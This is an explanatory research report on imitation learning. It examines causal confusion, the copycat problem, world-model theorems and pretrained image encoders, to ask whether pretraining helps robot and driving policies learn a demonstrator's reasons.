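# Do pretrained models help imitators learn the demonstrator's reasons?

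## What would it mean for an imitator to learn the demonstrator's reasons?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator that already has it. The demonstrator may be a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm, or a program with access to information that the learner will lack. The learner, or imitator, is a policy, which is a function that maps an observation, such as a camera image, to an action, such as a steering angle. Engineers use imitation when a skill is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

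Recordings show what the demonstrator did, but usually not why. The demonstrator's reasons include both what they were responding to and what the action was for. For example, a driver brakes because a pedestrian has stepped into the road, and does so to avoid hitting the pedestrian. An imitator that brakes on all the right frames of the recording may have learned both reasons, only the first, or neither.

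Many imitators now start from a model pretrained on large collections of images, text or video. Some researchers expect this pretraining to help the imitator learn the demonstrator's reasons. To test this, we need to know how imitators go wrong without pretraining and what would count as learning those reasons.

### Behavioural cloning and its blind spot

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats the recordings as a set of worked answers. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the recipe: collect demonstrations, choose an architecture for the policy, choose a loss function, then adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss small. If the policy outputs probabilities, training usually maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions $a_t$ given the observations $o_t$:

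$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

If the policy outputs a number, such as a steering angle, training usually minimises the mean squared error over the $N$ recorded frames:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big(\pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t\big)^2$$

Both formulas compare the imitator's action with the demonstrator's, frame by frame. Neither has a term for which part of the observation produced the action. If two cues always appear together in the recordings, a policy that depends on one gets the same score as a policy that depends on the other. Validating on held-out recordings, the standard guard against overfitting, does not distinguish the two policies either, because the cues appear together in those recordings too.

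Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how well a network's score on recorded data predicts how it drives. They recorded 80 hours of driving by an automated demonstrator in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, trained a range of steering networks, and compared each network's prediction error with its success at reaching a destination. The correlation was weak, especially for the set-up that most earlier work had used, a single forward-facing camera on the demonstrator's own routes. Two networks with identical error could drive very differently. Error on images from sideways-facing cameras tracked driving quality better, though, and some alternative error measures correlated with it more than 60% better than squared error did.

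An imitator may score well but drive badly for several reasons. One possible reason is that small mistakes carry it into situations the demonstrator never visited, where the mistakes compound. *Physical AI* recommends that engineers check data coverage, history length and training choices before blaming supervised learning itself. Reliance on the wrong cue is a more specific fault, which took a different kind of experiment to expose.

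### Causal confusion

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two networks trained to imitate the same driver. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but B drives well and A does not. The extra information makes A worse because the dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, so when A drives and nobody else presses the pedal, the light never comes on and A never brakes.

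The mistake of taking a correlate of the demonstrator's action for its cause has become known as causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues define it in terms of interventions. Some variables in an observation influence the demonstrator's action, while others only correlate with it because the previous state and action influenced both. Ordinary cloning estimates $p(a \mid o)$, how the demonstrator acted when the observation happened to be $o$, but a robust imitator needs $p(a \mid do(o))$, how the demonstrator would act if somebody set the observation to $o$. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction between predicting an action and determining how it would change under an intervention. In the car example, if somebody switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would carry on as before.

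De Haan and colleagues found the problem illustrated by the car in experiments on standard control tasks and Atari games. They added the demonstrator's previous action to the input, which in the games meant printing it as a small number on the screen, and kept the network architecture and demonstrations the same. Across the tasks, the policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed altogether. In Pong, the policy with the printed number had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played.

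They also cited results that Wang and colleagues had published that year on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The results compared a policy that received the car's past positions with one that did not.

| Policy | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

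How strongly a variable correlates with the demonstrator's action in the recordings is a poor guide to whether it causes that action. In the altered version of MountainCar, a toy task with a car in a valley, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, while the irrelevant variable shared 0.654. A learner that ranked its inputs this way would put the irrelevant variable ahead of one of the causes. A standard algorithm for causal discovery also fails here, since it would classify none of the three as a cause.

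De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment. They trained one network to act on any chosen subset of the variables, then found the right subset by testing candidates in the environment or by querying the demonstrator. This worked on their test tasks, which they describe as simpler, synthetic stand-ins for realistic ones, but it depended on how the input was represented. When they mixed MountainCar's three variables together with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after the same number of trials, and from −140 to −165 after the same number of queries. This gives some early reason to hope that a better representation helps an imitator find causes, although their method relies on interventions, which plain cloning doesn't use.

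### The copycat problem

In all of these experiments the misleading variable was the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argued that this is the most frequent form of causal confusion. They named it the copycat problem, because the imitator predicts the next action mainly from the ones before it. They expected it wherever the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can recover past actions from its input. The input doesn't have to include the past actions explicitly, because two consecutive camera frames show whether the car was moving.

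An imitator can match a driver on almost every frame by copying the previous action, without learning why the driver brakes. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames in which ten pedestrians cross, one after another with gaps between them, and the driver brakes for 20 frames each time. Copying the previous action gives the wrong answer on only 20 frames, the ten where braking starts and the ten where it stops.

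| Policy | Frames wrong | Score on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 200 | 80% |
| Brake for pedestrians, but misjudge 3% of frames | 30 | 97% |
| Repeat the previous action | 20 | 98% |

The previous action is the driver's in the recording, but the imitator's own on the road. A copycat that starts out not braking therefore repeats that action at every frame and never brakes for anybody. The policy in the middle row would stop for most pedestrians, yet it scores worse than the copycat.

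Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, put the comparison into a formula. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of frames at which the action changes in a way that past actions do not predict, and count each such frame as an error of 1. Training then favours copying whenever

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

where the left side is the recorded-data error of the policy that would in fact perform best. In the example, 0.03 exceeds 0.02. The authors concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some third policy might beat the copycat on both counts. It does locate the two places where one can push. Engineers can give the rare frames more weight, or they can make the task easier to learn, so that the good policy's error falls. A pretrained model that cut misjudged frames from 3% to 1% would reverse the inequality.

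In 2020, Wen and colleagues tested for copying directly. They cloned demonstrators on six simulated robots, hiding velocities and supplying one past observation, and then trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The clones were more predictable than their demonstrators on all six robots, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move. To reduce copying, the researchers trained the policy against an adversary, a second network that learns to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. The adversary also receives the next action, so training does not push the policy to discard information the two actions share. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the plain clone's prediction error was about a tenth that of a policy trained with the adversary alone (0.89 against 9.48, in thousandths), and it earned less than half the reward (293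 against 683).

With the full method, the cheetah's reward rose from 820 to 1,250, close to the demonstrator's 1,336. The humanoid's rose from 565 to 671, far below the demonstrator's 4,963. These policies all received joint positions as numbers. For policies that take images as input, Wen and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that "the improvement in image-based experiments is not significant yet", and they called causal confusion in image-based control an open question.

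The follow-up work supported that caution. In the 2021 paper, the adversarial method completed 35.7% of test drives in dense CARLA traffic, compared with 33.0% for plain cloning from a history of frames, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A policy that saw only the current frame completed 42.7%. The policy with history reached 43.4%, about the same as the single-frame policy, when training gave extra weight to the frames where the action changes.

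History was still useful. The single-frame policy had also received the car's speed as a number. When the researchers withheld speed from every policy, the single-frame policy's success fell to 9.2%, while plain cloning with history reached 25.7% and the reweighted version reached 36.8%. Past frames contain both the information missing from a single frame and the shortcut, so a longer history includes more of both.

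Every driving policy in the CARLA comparison, including the copycats, started from an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. So this pretraining was not enough to keep a policy from becoming a copycat. Nobody ran the same comparison without pretraining, so we don't know whether it helped.

A year later, *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) made images more tractable by splitting the policy in two. One part sees the past frames and learns to predict only the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, so the previous action itself is of little use to it. The other part combines the resulting features with the current frame. In dense traffic in the training town, without speed readings, successful drives rose from 34.1 with plain cloning to 52.0, compared with 41.9 for reweighting.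 Copying still occurs, however. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which concerns a drone controller built on pretrained predictive features, reports a policy that copies its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

### Three achievements and how to test for them

The claim that such a policy "learned the right thing" can mean at least three things. This report separates these meanings to compare studies that use similar names for different measurements. The papers above do not sort their results this way.

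A policy can have the right *features*, meaning that the relevant variable can be read from its internal representation. Researchers usually test this by training a small extra network, called a probe, to predict the variable from the representation. Chuang and colleagues used a probe to look for an unwanted variable, the previous action, and found it harder to recover from their features (error 7.50, in hundredths) than from those of a plain clone (4.83). A probe for the pedestrian would show whether the imitator's representation distinguishes an occupied road from an empty one. Even if it does, the part of the policy that picks the action might not use that information, so a copycat car could represent every pedestrian accurately and still fail to brake.

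Showing that a policy acts on the right *causes* is harder, because it requires changing the policy's inputs. The action should change when the relevant variable changes, and stay the same when only a correlate does. Chuang and colleagues tested a version of the second condition. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to drive on, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still but the road ahead was the same. The plain clone switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, the reweighted policy in 22.96%, and their own policy in 16.18%. They count every switch as an error, which may be slightly harsh, since the swap also erases the motion of other vehicles. A more serious limit is that a policy that never stops would make no errors on this test, so one also has to test cases where the policy should stop,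 such as when a pedestrian is added to the road.

Sharing the demonstrator's *goal* takes more than responding to the right cause. Suppose the car is on ice and the brake no longer slows it. A driver who was braking to avoid hitting the pedestrian will steer away instead. An imitator can brake because of the pedestrian, as the driver did, and still keep pressing the brake when it has no effect. A policy that shares the goal would find another way to achieve it when the usual one stops working, and this can be tested.

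Two works on the theory of agency support this kind of test. *Discovering Agents* (2022) characterises agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a related thought experiment to define intention. An agent intends an outcome if another policy would serve the agent just as well were that outcome guaranteed. For example, a recommender algorithm shows addictive content in order to keep a user watching if any other content would do as well were the user guaranteed to keep watching. By the same reasoning, a driver brakes for a pedestrian's sake if the driver would have been happy to keep going had the pedestrian been certain to stay unhurt.

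In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduce something close to a goals test for robots. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the task in its own scene. The test has four levels. At the first, the scene matches the video. At the second, the objects have moved, and at the third, a different object of the same kind is used. At the fourth, the robot has to achieve the same goal using an object with a different function, such as filling a cup from a tap when the person used a teapot. In trials on a real robot, human judges rated the average success of four policies at 0.42, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.29 on the four levels, respectively.

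The average drop is suggestive, but the policies differed a good deal. The strongest, XSkill, fell from 0.56 to 0.29 at the last step, while another stayed at 0.33. A robot may also fail with the tap because taps are hard to operate, whatever its goal. Success is ambiguous too, because the policies had trained on every grade of mismatch, with ten demonstrations of each test task. Some of the successes at the top grade may therefore come from fitting examples of the substitute rather than working out what the person wanted. A cleaner test would keep the substitute out of training and show separately that the robot can handle it. Even then, the same demonstrations often fit more than one goal.

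### The kinds of pretraining

Pretraining could in principle help with any of the three, and different kinds could help in different ways. An image encoder is a network trained on large image collections to turn a picture into a list of numbers. Zhou and colleagues used two well-known encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and kept them frozen, so training on the demonstrations did not alter them. Object slots are a small set of vectors, each meant to describe one object in the scene, so that a policy might attend to the cup and ignore the tablecloth.

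A vision-language model learns from images and text together. A policy built on one, such as OpenVLA or π0.5, is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). VLAs take instructions in ordinary language, but *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) notes that they often disregard them, and groups this failure with causal confusion. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. A world-action model (WAM) is a policy built on a pretrained video model that learns to predict future frames and actions together. Language models learn from text, much of it about people and what they want, so they may help in guessing what a demonstrator was trying to do.

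## Why might pretraining help, and what can theory promise?

An imitator that starts from scratch has to learn both how to see and how to act from the same demonstrations. A few dozen recordings of somebody making coffee may show it where the cup goes, but they are unlikely to teach it what a cup looks like from every angle. Pretraining lets it learn to see from other data. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that robot policies such as RT-2 and OpenVLA take their visual and semantic representations from large collections of images and text, then use demonstrations to connect those representations to actions. Zhu argues that this can help a policy cope with new objects, instructions and scenes. In the braking example, the network would already be able to recognise pedestrians and would only have to learn to brake for them.

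Pretraining may also change which rules are simple. In raw pixels, "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" is a complicated function because pedestrians come in all shapes and positions, whereas "brake if the dashboard light is on" depends on a few pixels that never move. Neural networks often learn simple rules before complicated ones, so a network that starts from pixels will tend to learn the light rule first. If a pretrained representation has one feature for pedestrians, either rule needs only a single weight, so the light rule is no longer simpler.

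In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about the amount of data. They assume that a linear policy computes the action from $d$ features, that the human's actions contain random noise with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, and that the features vary independently with variance $\sigma_\phi^2$. After $N$ samples, each estimated weight has a variance of about $\sigma_\epsilon^2/(N\sigma_\phi^2)$. The total squared error over $d$ weights is then about $d\sigma_\epsilon^2/(N\sigma_\phi^2)$, so $N$ has to grow in proportion to $d$ to keep the error constant. This is weaker than the exponential growth they infer from the formula. Reducing $d$ still greatly reduces the data needed, since a small colour image has about 150,000 pixel values and a pretrained encoder can reduce it to around a thousand features.

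By learning to predict the next frame of a video, a model can pick up how scenes change and how objects interact, and it may then need less demonstration data. Zhu points out that ordinary video is far more abundant than robot recordings and that a model can learn from it without action labels. Each frame also provides a lot to learn from, since a predicted image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, whereas a robot arm's action may consist of seven.

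Another, more theoretical argument for pretraining starts from several theorems showing that any sufficiently robust or general agent must have learned a model of its world. If all such agents have one, it seems sensible to give the imitator a world model from the start.

### Perfect and imperfect shortcuts

How much any of this helps depends on how well the shortcut fits the demonstrations. An imperfect shortcut is easier to learn than the true rule, but it makes mistakes on the training data that the true rule, if learned well, would avoid. There are no such mistakes when the shortcut is perfect, because it fits the training data just as well as the true rule.

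The shortcut of copying the previous action fails whenever the driver starts or stops braking, so a policy that recognised pedestrians well enough would beat it. But a real network can combine visual input with its previous action.

In the recording with ten pedestrians, the driver starts to brake on only 10 of the 800 frames where the car was not braking a moment earlier. Without information about the road, the odds on these frames are therefore 79 to 1 against braking. If the network's pedestrian detector errs at random on 3% of frames, it is about 32 times as likely to report a pedestrian when there is one as when there isn't (0.97 divided by 0.03), so a report changes the odds to 79 to 32 against. The most accurate prediction is still to drive on, even though the network has detected the pedestrian. If the detector errs on only 1% of frames, a report is 99 times as likely when there is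 a pedestrian. The odds become 99 to 79 in favour of braking, and the most accurate prediction is to brake.

Better features can therefore remove the advantage of an imperfect shortcut without changing the demonstrations, but how good they need to be depends on the recording. If the camera had filmed the same drive at three times the frame rate, the driver would start to brake on 10 of about 2,400 such frames. Even with the better detector, the most accurate prediction would again be to drive on, unless the network could combine evidence from several frames.

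### The cup and the bowl

Dai and colleagues give an example of a perfect shortcut. A person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands next to the cup. The person pays attention only to the cup, but the robot could learn to reach for either the cup or the place beside the bowl, and it would succeed in training either way.

They show why with a linear regression. Let $X$ hold the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, in each of $N$ samples, let $Y$ hold what the camera sees, and let $U$ hold the human's actions. The robot looks for a matrix of weights $W$ such that

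$$U = [X\;Y]\,W$$

Here $W$ combines the encoder, which extracts features, with the policy, which acts on them. Leave out noise, so that the human's own weights $W^*$ fit perfectly. If no column of $[X\;Y]$ is a combination of the others, $W^*$ is the only solution. But if the bowl's position always follows from the cup's, there are non-zero matrices $V$ for which $[X\;Y]\,V = 0$, and then

$$[X\;Y]\,(W^* + V) = [X\;Y]\,W^* = U$$

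So the weights $W^* + V$ also fit every demonstration perfectly. When somebody moves the bowl, $[X\;Y]_{\text{test}}\,V$ is no longer zero, and the robot's actions differ from the human's.

Suppose the bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of the cup. The table shows where three rules send the robot's hand, in centimetres along the counter.

| Rule | Training: cup at 30, bowl at 20 | Training: cup at 60, bowl at 50 | Test: cup at 50, bowl at 10 |
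|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cup | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Go 10 cm to the right of the bowl | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Go halfway between those two points | 30 | 60 | 35 |

More demonstrations with the same arrangement add rows to the matrix but don't remove $V$. Dai and colleagues write that the problem remains "regardless of how many demonstrations the human provides". They apply this argument to any non-zero correlation between inputs, which is too broad, because the argument only works when one input follows exactly from the others. If the person had moved the bowl in just one demonstration, only the first rule in the table would have fitted all the data. With noisy actions and a large network, one exception in a thousand may have little effect. But it makes the shortcut imperfect, so better features can help.

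With a perfect shortcut, the choice between the rules depends on the learning method. The regression in CIVIL uses the pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the two positions enter on the same scale, each measured from its average, this method weights them equally, and the robot goes to the halfway point. If a pretrained encoder represents the cup's position three times as strongly as the bowl's, the method puts 90% of the weight on the cup, and in the test the hand goes to 47 cm, close to the cup. If it represents the bowl's position three times as strongly, the hand goes to 23 cm.

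So pretraining can help with a perfect shortcut too, but only as a prior, a preference among rules that the learner brings to the demonstrations. Whether that preference is right depends on the demonstrator. A second person, who wanted the robot to reach for the place beside the bowl whatever stood there, could have produced identical recordings. An imitator that learned the first person's rule from those recordings would be wrong about the second person's rule, however good its features were.

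Priors can still help. People reach for cups more often than for places beside bowls, and a model that had learned this would usually guess correctly. To do better than a good guess, the imitator needs new information. Somebody could move the bowl, or let the robot experiment, as de Haan and colleagues did with their learner. Dai and colleagues ask the teacher to put markers on the objects that matter and describe them in words.

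### What the world-model theorems prove

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision, such as a doctor who sorts patients by risk. The environment consists of variables that may influence one another, such as a drug, an infection and a fever. A causal model of the environment specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

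The agent has to decide well, without retraining, after a wide range of changes to the environment, including setting any variable to a fixed value, shifting it by a fixed amount, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has taken place. Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, and that some changes alter the best decision.

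They conclude that anybody who knew the payoff function and the agent's decisions in all these changed environments could reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. For an optimal agent, the reconstruction is exact, apart from some finely tuned exceptions. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most a small amount $\delta$, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the reconstructed model may lack weak causal links.

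The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose the doctor has to flag everybody on a ward as infected or nobody, without examining them, and gains a point for each infected patient flagged but loses one for each healthy patient flagged. We want to know the probability $p$ that a patient is infected after taking a certain drug. We fill a fraction $q$ of the ward with patients who have taken the drug, and the rest with people we have made sure are healthy. The expected payoff per patient from flagging everybody is

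$$q(2p-1) - (1-q) = 2pq - 1$$

An optimal doctor therefore starts flagging patients when $q$ passes $1/(2p)$. If this happens at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. The doctor's decisions reveal the effect of an intervention, and further mixtures reveal the rest of the causal model in a similar way.

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy. Each goal has up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, sometimes with alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

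Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with probability one half and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound falls from about 0.105 at $n = 51$ to 0.033 at $n = 501$, so an agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model.

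To see where the estimate comes from, imagine a robot that can pull at a sticky drawer. We let it choose whether to aim for the drawer opening at most $r$ times in 100 pulls or more than $r$ times, and its first action commits it to that goal. A good agent picks "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and "at most $r$" when $r$ is large. If the drawer opens on 70% of pulls, the switch comes at about $r = 70$, so we can estimate the probability by varying $r$ and seeing where the robot switches. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are about equally likely to succeed, which makes the estimate less precise.

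Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's condition did not hold. The recovered model's average error still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem would suggest.

The result doesn't extend to myopic agents, which only pursue goals they can reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy implies no useful bound on the transition probabilities, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work.

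Behavioural cloning also predicts one action at a time, but this doesn't make a clone myopic, because the actions it copies may come from a demonstrator who planned far ahead. However, matching recorded actions doesn't establish the competence that the theorem assumes. For example, a copycat car that gets 98% of frames right may still fail at nearly every goal that involves a pedestrian.

The bound is also loose for rare events. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, it permits an error of 0.021 on an outcome with a probability of 0.01, about twice the probability itself. An agent could be quite general by this standard and still have learned nothing about pedestrians who step into the road one time in a hundred.

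### Agents that cannot see everything

A camera never shows the whole state of a kitchen or a street, so full observation is a strong assumption for imitators. Two papers from 2026 relax it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may choose actions at random, if $\delta$ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that, for a deterministic agent in a fully observed environment, choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover the model.

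The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. In the proof, a policy that moves at random fulfils the goals as well as any other, and the agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, between two alternatives. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that the result might fail if success counted for less the longer it took. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

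Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, works with observations instead. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and only has to do well on average. Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must then distinguish between two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. For example, a driver has to remember that a child has just run behind a parked van, because the road ahead looks the same as if nobody were there.

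An agent can win bets without knowing the exact odds, though. It should make the same even-money bet on an event with a 70% chance as on one with a 90% chance. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the probabilities if the agent also chooses between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

For imitators, the more important limit is that under these theorems the memory must keep the distinctions the tests require, but needn't discard anything else. A policy could remember both the child behind the van and its own previous action, and still copy that action in situations that no bet covered.

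### From a world model to the demonstrator's reasons

The theorems show that competence implies a world model. The case for pretraining needs the converse, that a world model leads to competence. Richens and Everitt prove a version of the converse, in which an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after the environment changes, provided the payoff function is also known. A clone has recorded actions instead of a payoff function, and it is trained to match them. Even with a perfect model of how kitchens work, it could still match the recordings by reaching for the place beside the bowl.

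Pretraining may not produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt caution that no agent can learn one from training data that do not identify it. In their example, a learner with unlimited examples of features and labels can learn how often each combination occurs without learning whether the features cause the labels or the reverse.

Similar doubts apply to video. Zhu notes that a model which predicts frames without knowing the actions will average over whatever the people in the videos did. It could learn to predict that cars slow down after their brake lights come on without learning that the lights don't slow the car. Zhu also warns that a model trained to predict its own internal features may keep those that are easy to predict and lose those that matter for decisions. In the extreme case, the encoder gives every scene the same description, which is perfectly predictable but useless.

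Even a correct predictive model can fail to identify causes. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It needs this knowledge only when the environment changes. The copycat car and the misled robot arm fail because something has changed since the recordings, so the 2024 theorem is closer to their problem than the 2025 one. However, the 2024 theorem assumes an agent that already copes with such changes.

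The theorems leave out the demonstrator's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and an agent's policy to find the agent's goal. Their own theorem uses the policy and the goal to recover the world model. An imitator that is to share the demonstrator's goal faces the inverse reinforcement learning problem, which takes a world model as an input.

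A pretrained world model could therefore help work out what the demonstrator wanted. It could predict that reaching for the cup and reaching for the place beside the bowl would lead to different results if the bowl were elsewhere. It could not predict which result the person would prefer, because that depends on the person's goal. According to earlier work that Richens and colleagues cite, even someone who knows the demonstrator's optimal policy can fully determine the goal only by seeing that policy in several environments. The coffee robot would therefore need to see what the person does when the bowl is somewhere else.

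## Do pretrained image encoders and object slots keep policies off irrelevant cues?

The simplest way to give an imitator pretraining is to place a ready-made image encoder in front of its policy. At each moment $t$, the encoder $\phi$ turns the camera image $o_t$ into one or more vectors. A second network, $\pi_\theta$, combines these with the robot's joint positions $j_t$ and outputs an action:

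$$\hat a_t = \pi_\theta\big(\phi(o_t),\, j_t\big)$$

When the encoder is frozen, training on the demonstrations changes only $\theta$, so a few dozen demonstrations cannot overwrite what the encoder learned from millions of images. The policy can still learn a shortcut from them, because $\pi_\theta$ can use anything in the encoder's output, and an encoder that represents a kitchen well will represent both the cup and the tablecloth. A drawback of freezing is that the policy cannot recover a detail that the encoder leaves out.

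### Global, dense and slot features

Encoders differ in how they divide up an image. A global feature is a single vector for the whole image, while dense features are a grid of vectors, one for each part. A vision transformer (ViT), a common type of image network, typically cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and produces 196 vectors. ResNet-50, an older design, produces a 7-by-7 grid. Slots are far fewer, often about ten, and each should follow one object or region wherever it is in the image.

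Suppose the robot has to reach for a cup on a patterned tablecloth. A global vector mixes information about the cup and the cloth, so the policy has to learn from the demonstrations how to tell them apart. Dense features separate them by location, but the policy has to work out which of the 196 patches show the cup, and the answer changes whenever the cup moves. With slots, one vector should describe the cup and another the cloth.

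In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that dividing a scene into a few objects makes a policy more robust, because the policy becomes less sensitive to low-level appearance and less reliant on spurious correlations. These are separate claims, since a policy could recognise the cup under any lighting and still decide where to reach based on something else in the scene.

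### How slot attention works

Slots usually come from slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It sorts the dense features of an image, $X_1,\dots,X_N$, into a much smaller set of slots, $S_1,\dots,S_K$. The slots begin as random draws from a learned distribution, and the module updates them over several rounds. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation for one round.

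The module first scores how well each patch matches each slot:

$$M_{i,j} = \frac{k(X_i)\cdot q(S_j)}{\sqrt D}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned projections and $D$ is the length of the projected vectors. It then converts the scores for each patch into shares that add up to one across the slots:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{e^{M_{i,1}} + e^{M_{i,2}} + \dots + e^{M_{i,K}}}$$

Finally, each slot adds up the patches in proportion to its shares and updates itself:

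$$S_j^{(t)} = \mathrm{GRU}\Big(S_j^{(t-1)},\ \sum_i W_{i,j}\,v(X_i)\Big)$$

The function $v$ is another learned projection, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a small network that blends a slot's old value with the new information.

The second step is the main reason different slots tend to settle on different parts of the image. Suppose a patch showing part of the cup has scores of 3 for the first slot, 1 for the second and 0 for the third. The shares are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the patch goes to the first slot. If the second slot's score rose to 3 as well, the first slot's share would fall to 0.49, because any weight one slot gains on a patch is weight the others lose. Ordinary attention normalises over the patches instead, which would allow every slot to put most of its weight on the cup.

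Training slots requires no labelled objects. In the models Chapin's group uses, a decoder rebuilds the image features from the slots alone, and training reduces the reconstruction error. Because ten slot vectors must represent 196 patches, the error is smaller if each vector covers patches that belong together. This objective does not involve a task, an action or a demonstrator.

### The 2023 comparison of encoders

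Before roboticists tested slots on realistic manipulation, many hoped that more relevant data, such as first-person video of people handling objects, would give them robust features. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 pretrained encoders, including four designed for manipulation or control. They froze each encoder and used behavioural cloning to train policies on ten simulated tasks. Five were kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave, and five were tabletop tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as hammering a nail. They did three training runs for each of two camera angles per task, which produced 60 policies per encoder.

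The researchers then changed the lighting or textures, or added one, three or nine household objects to the scene, without retraining. Two of the encoders designed for robots, R3M and VIP, had comfortably beaten standard ones in the original scenes. In the changed scenes, the best encoder designed for robots ranked only seventh of the 15. One encoder in this group, a version of MVP trained on images of people handling objects, saw its success rate fall from 39.86% to 6.63%. Training on more data, or on more relevant data, did not guarantee robustness. The first-person video collection Ego4D contributed 4.5 million frames, while ImageNet has about 1.2 million images.

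Among the ViTs, the best predictor of robustness was how well an encoder's attention picked out objects, which it had not been trained to do. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the area where the attention and the object overlap by the total area they cover together. If the attention covers 60 patches, the object covers 40, and 30 are in both, the index is 30/70, or 0.43. The index predicted success in changed scenes better than ImageNet accuracy or a preference for shape over texture did. The encoders with the highest index also kept the highest success rates as the number of extra objects grew.

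As a check, Burns and colleagues used 50 demonstrations to train a real two-armed robot to pick up a screwdriver, then moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light. A policy that started from MoCo-v3, a general-purpose encoder with a high index, succeeded in four of ten trials, compared with none for MVP. So few trials are weak evidence, but the failures fit the explanation. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy usually located it but sometimes gripped it badly.

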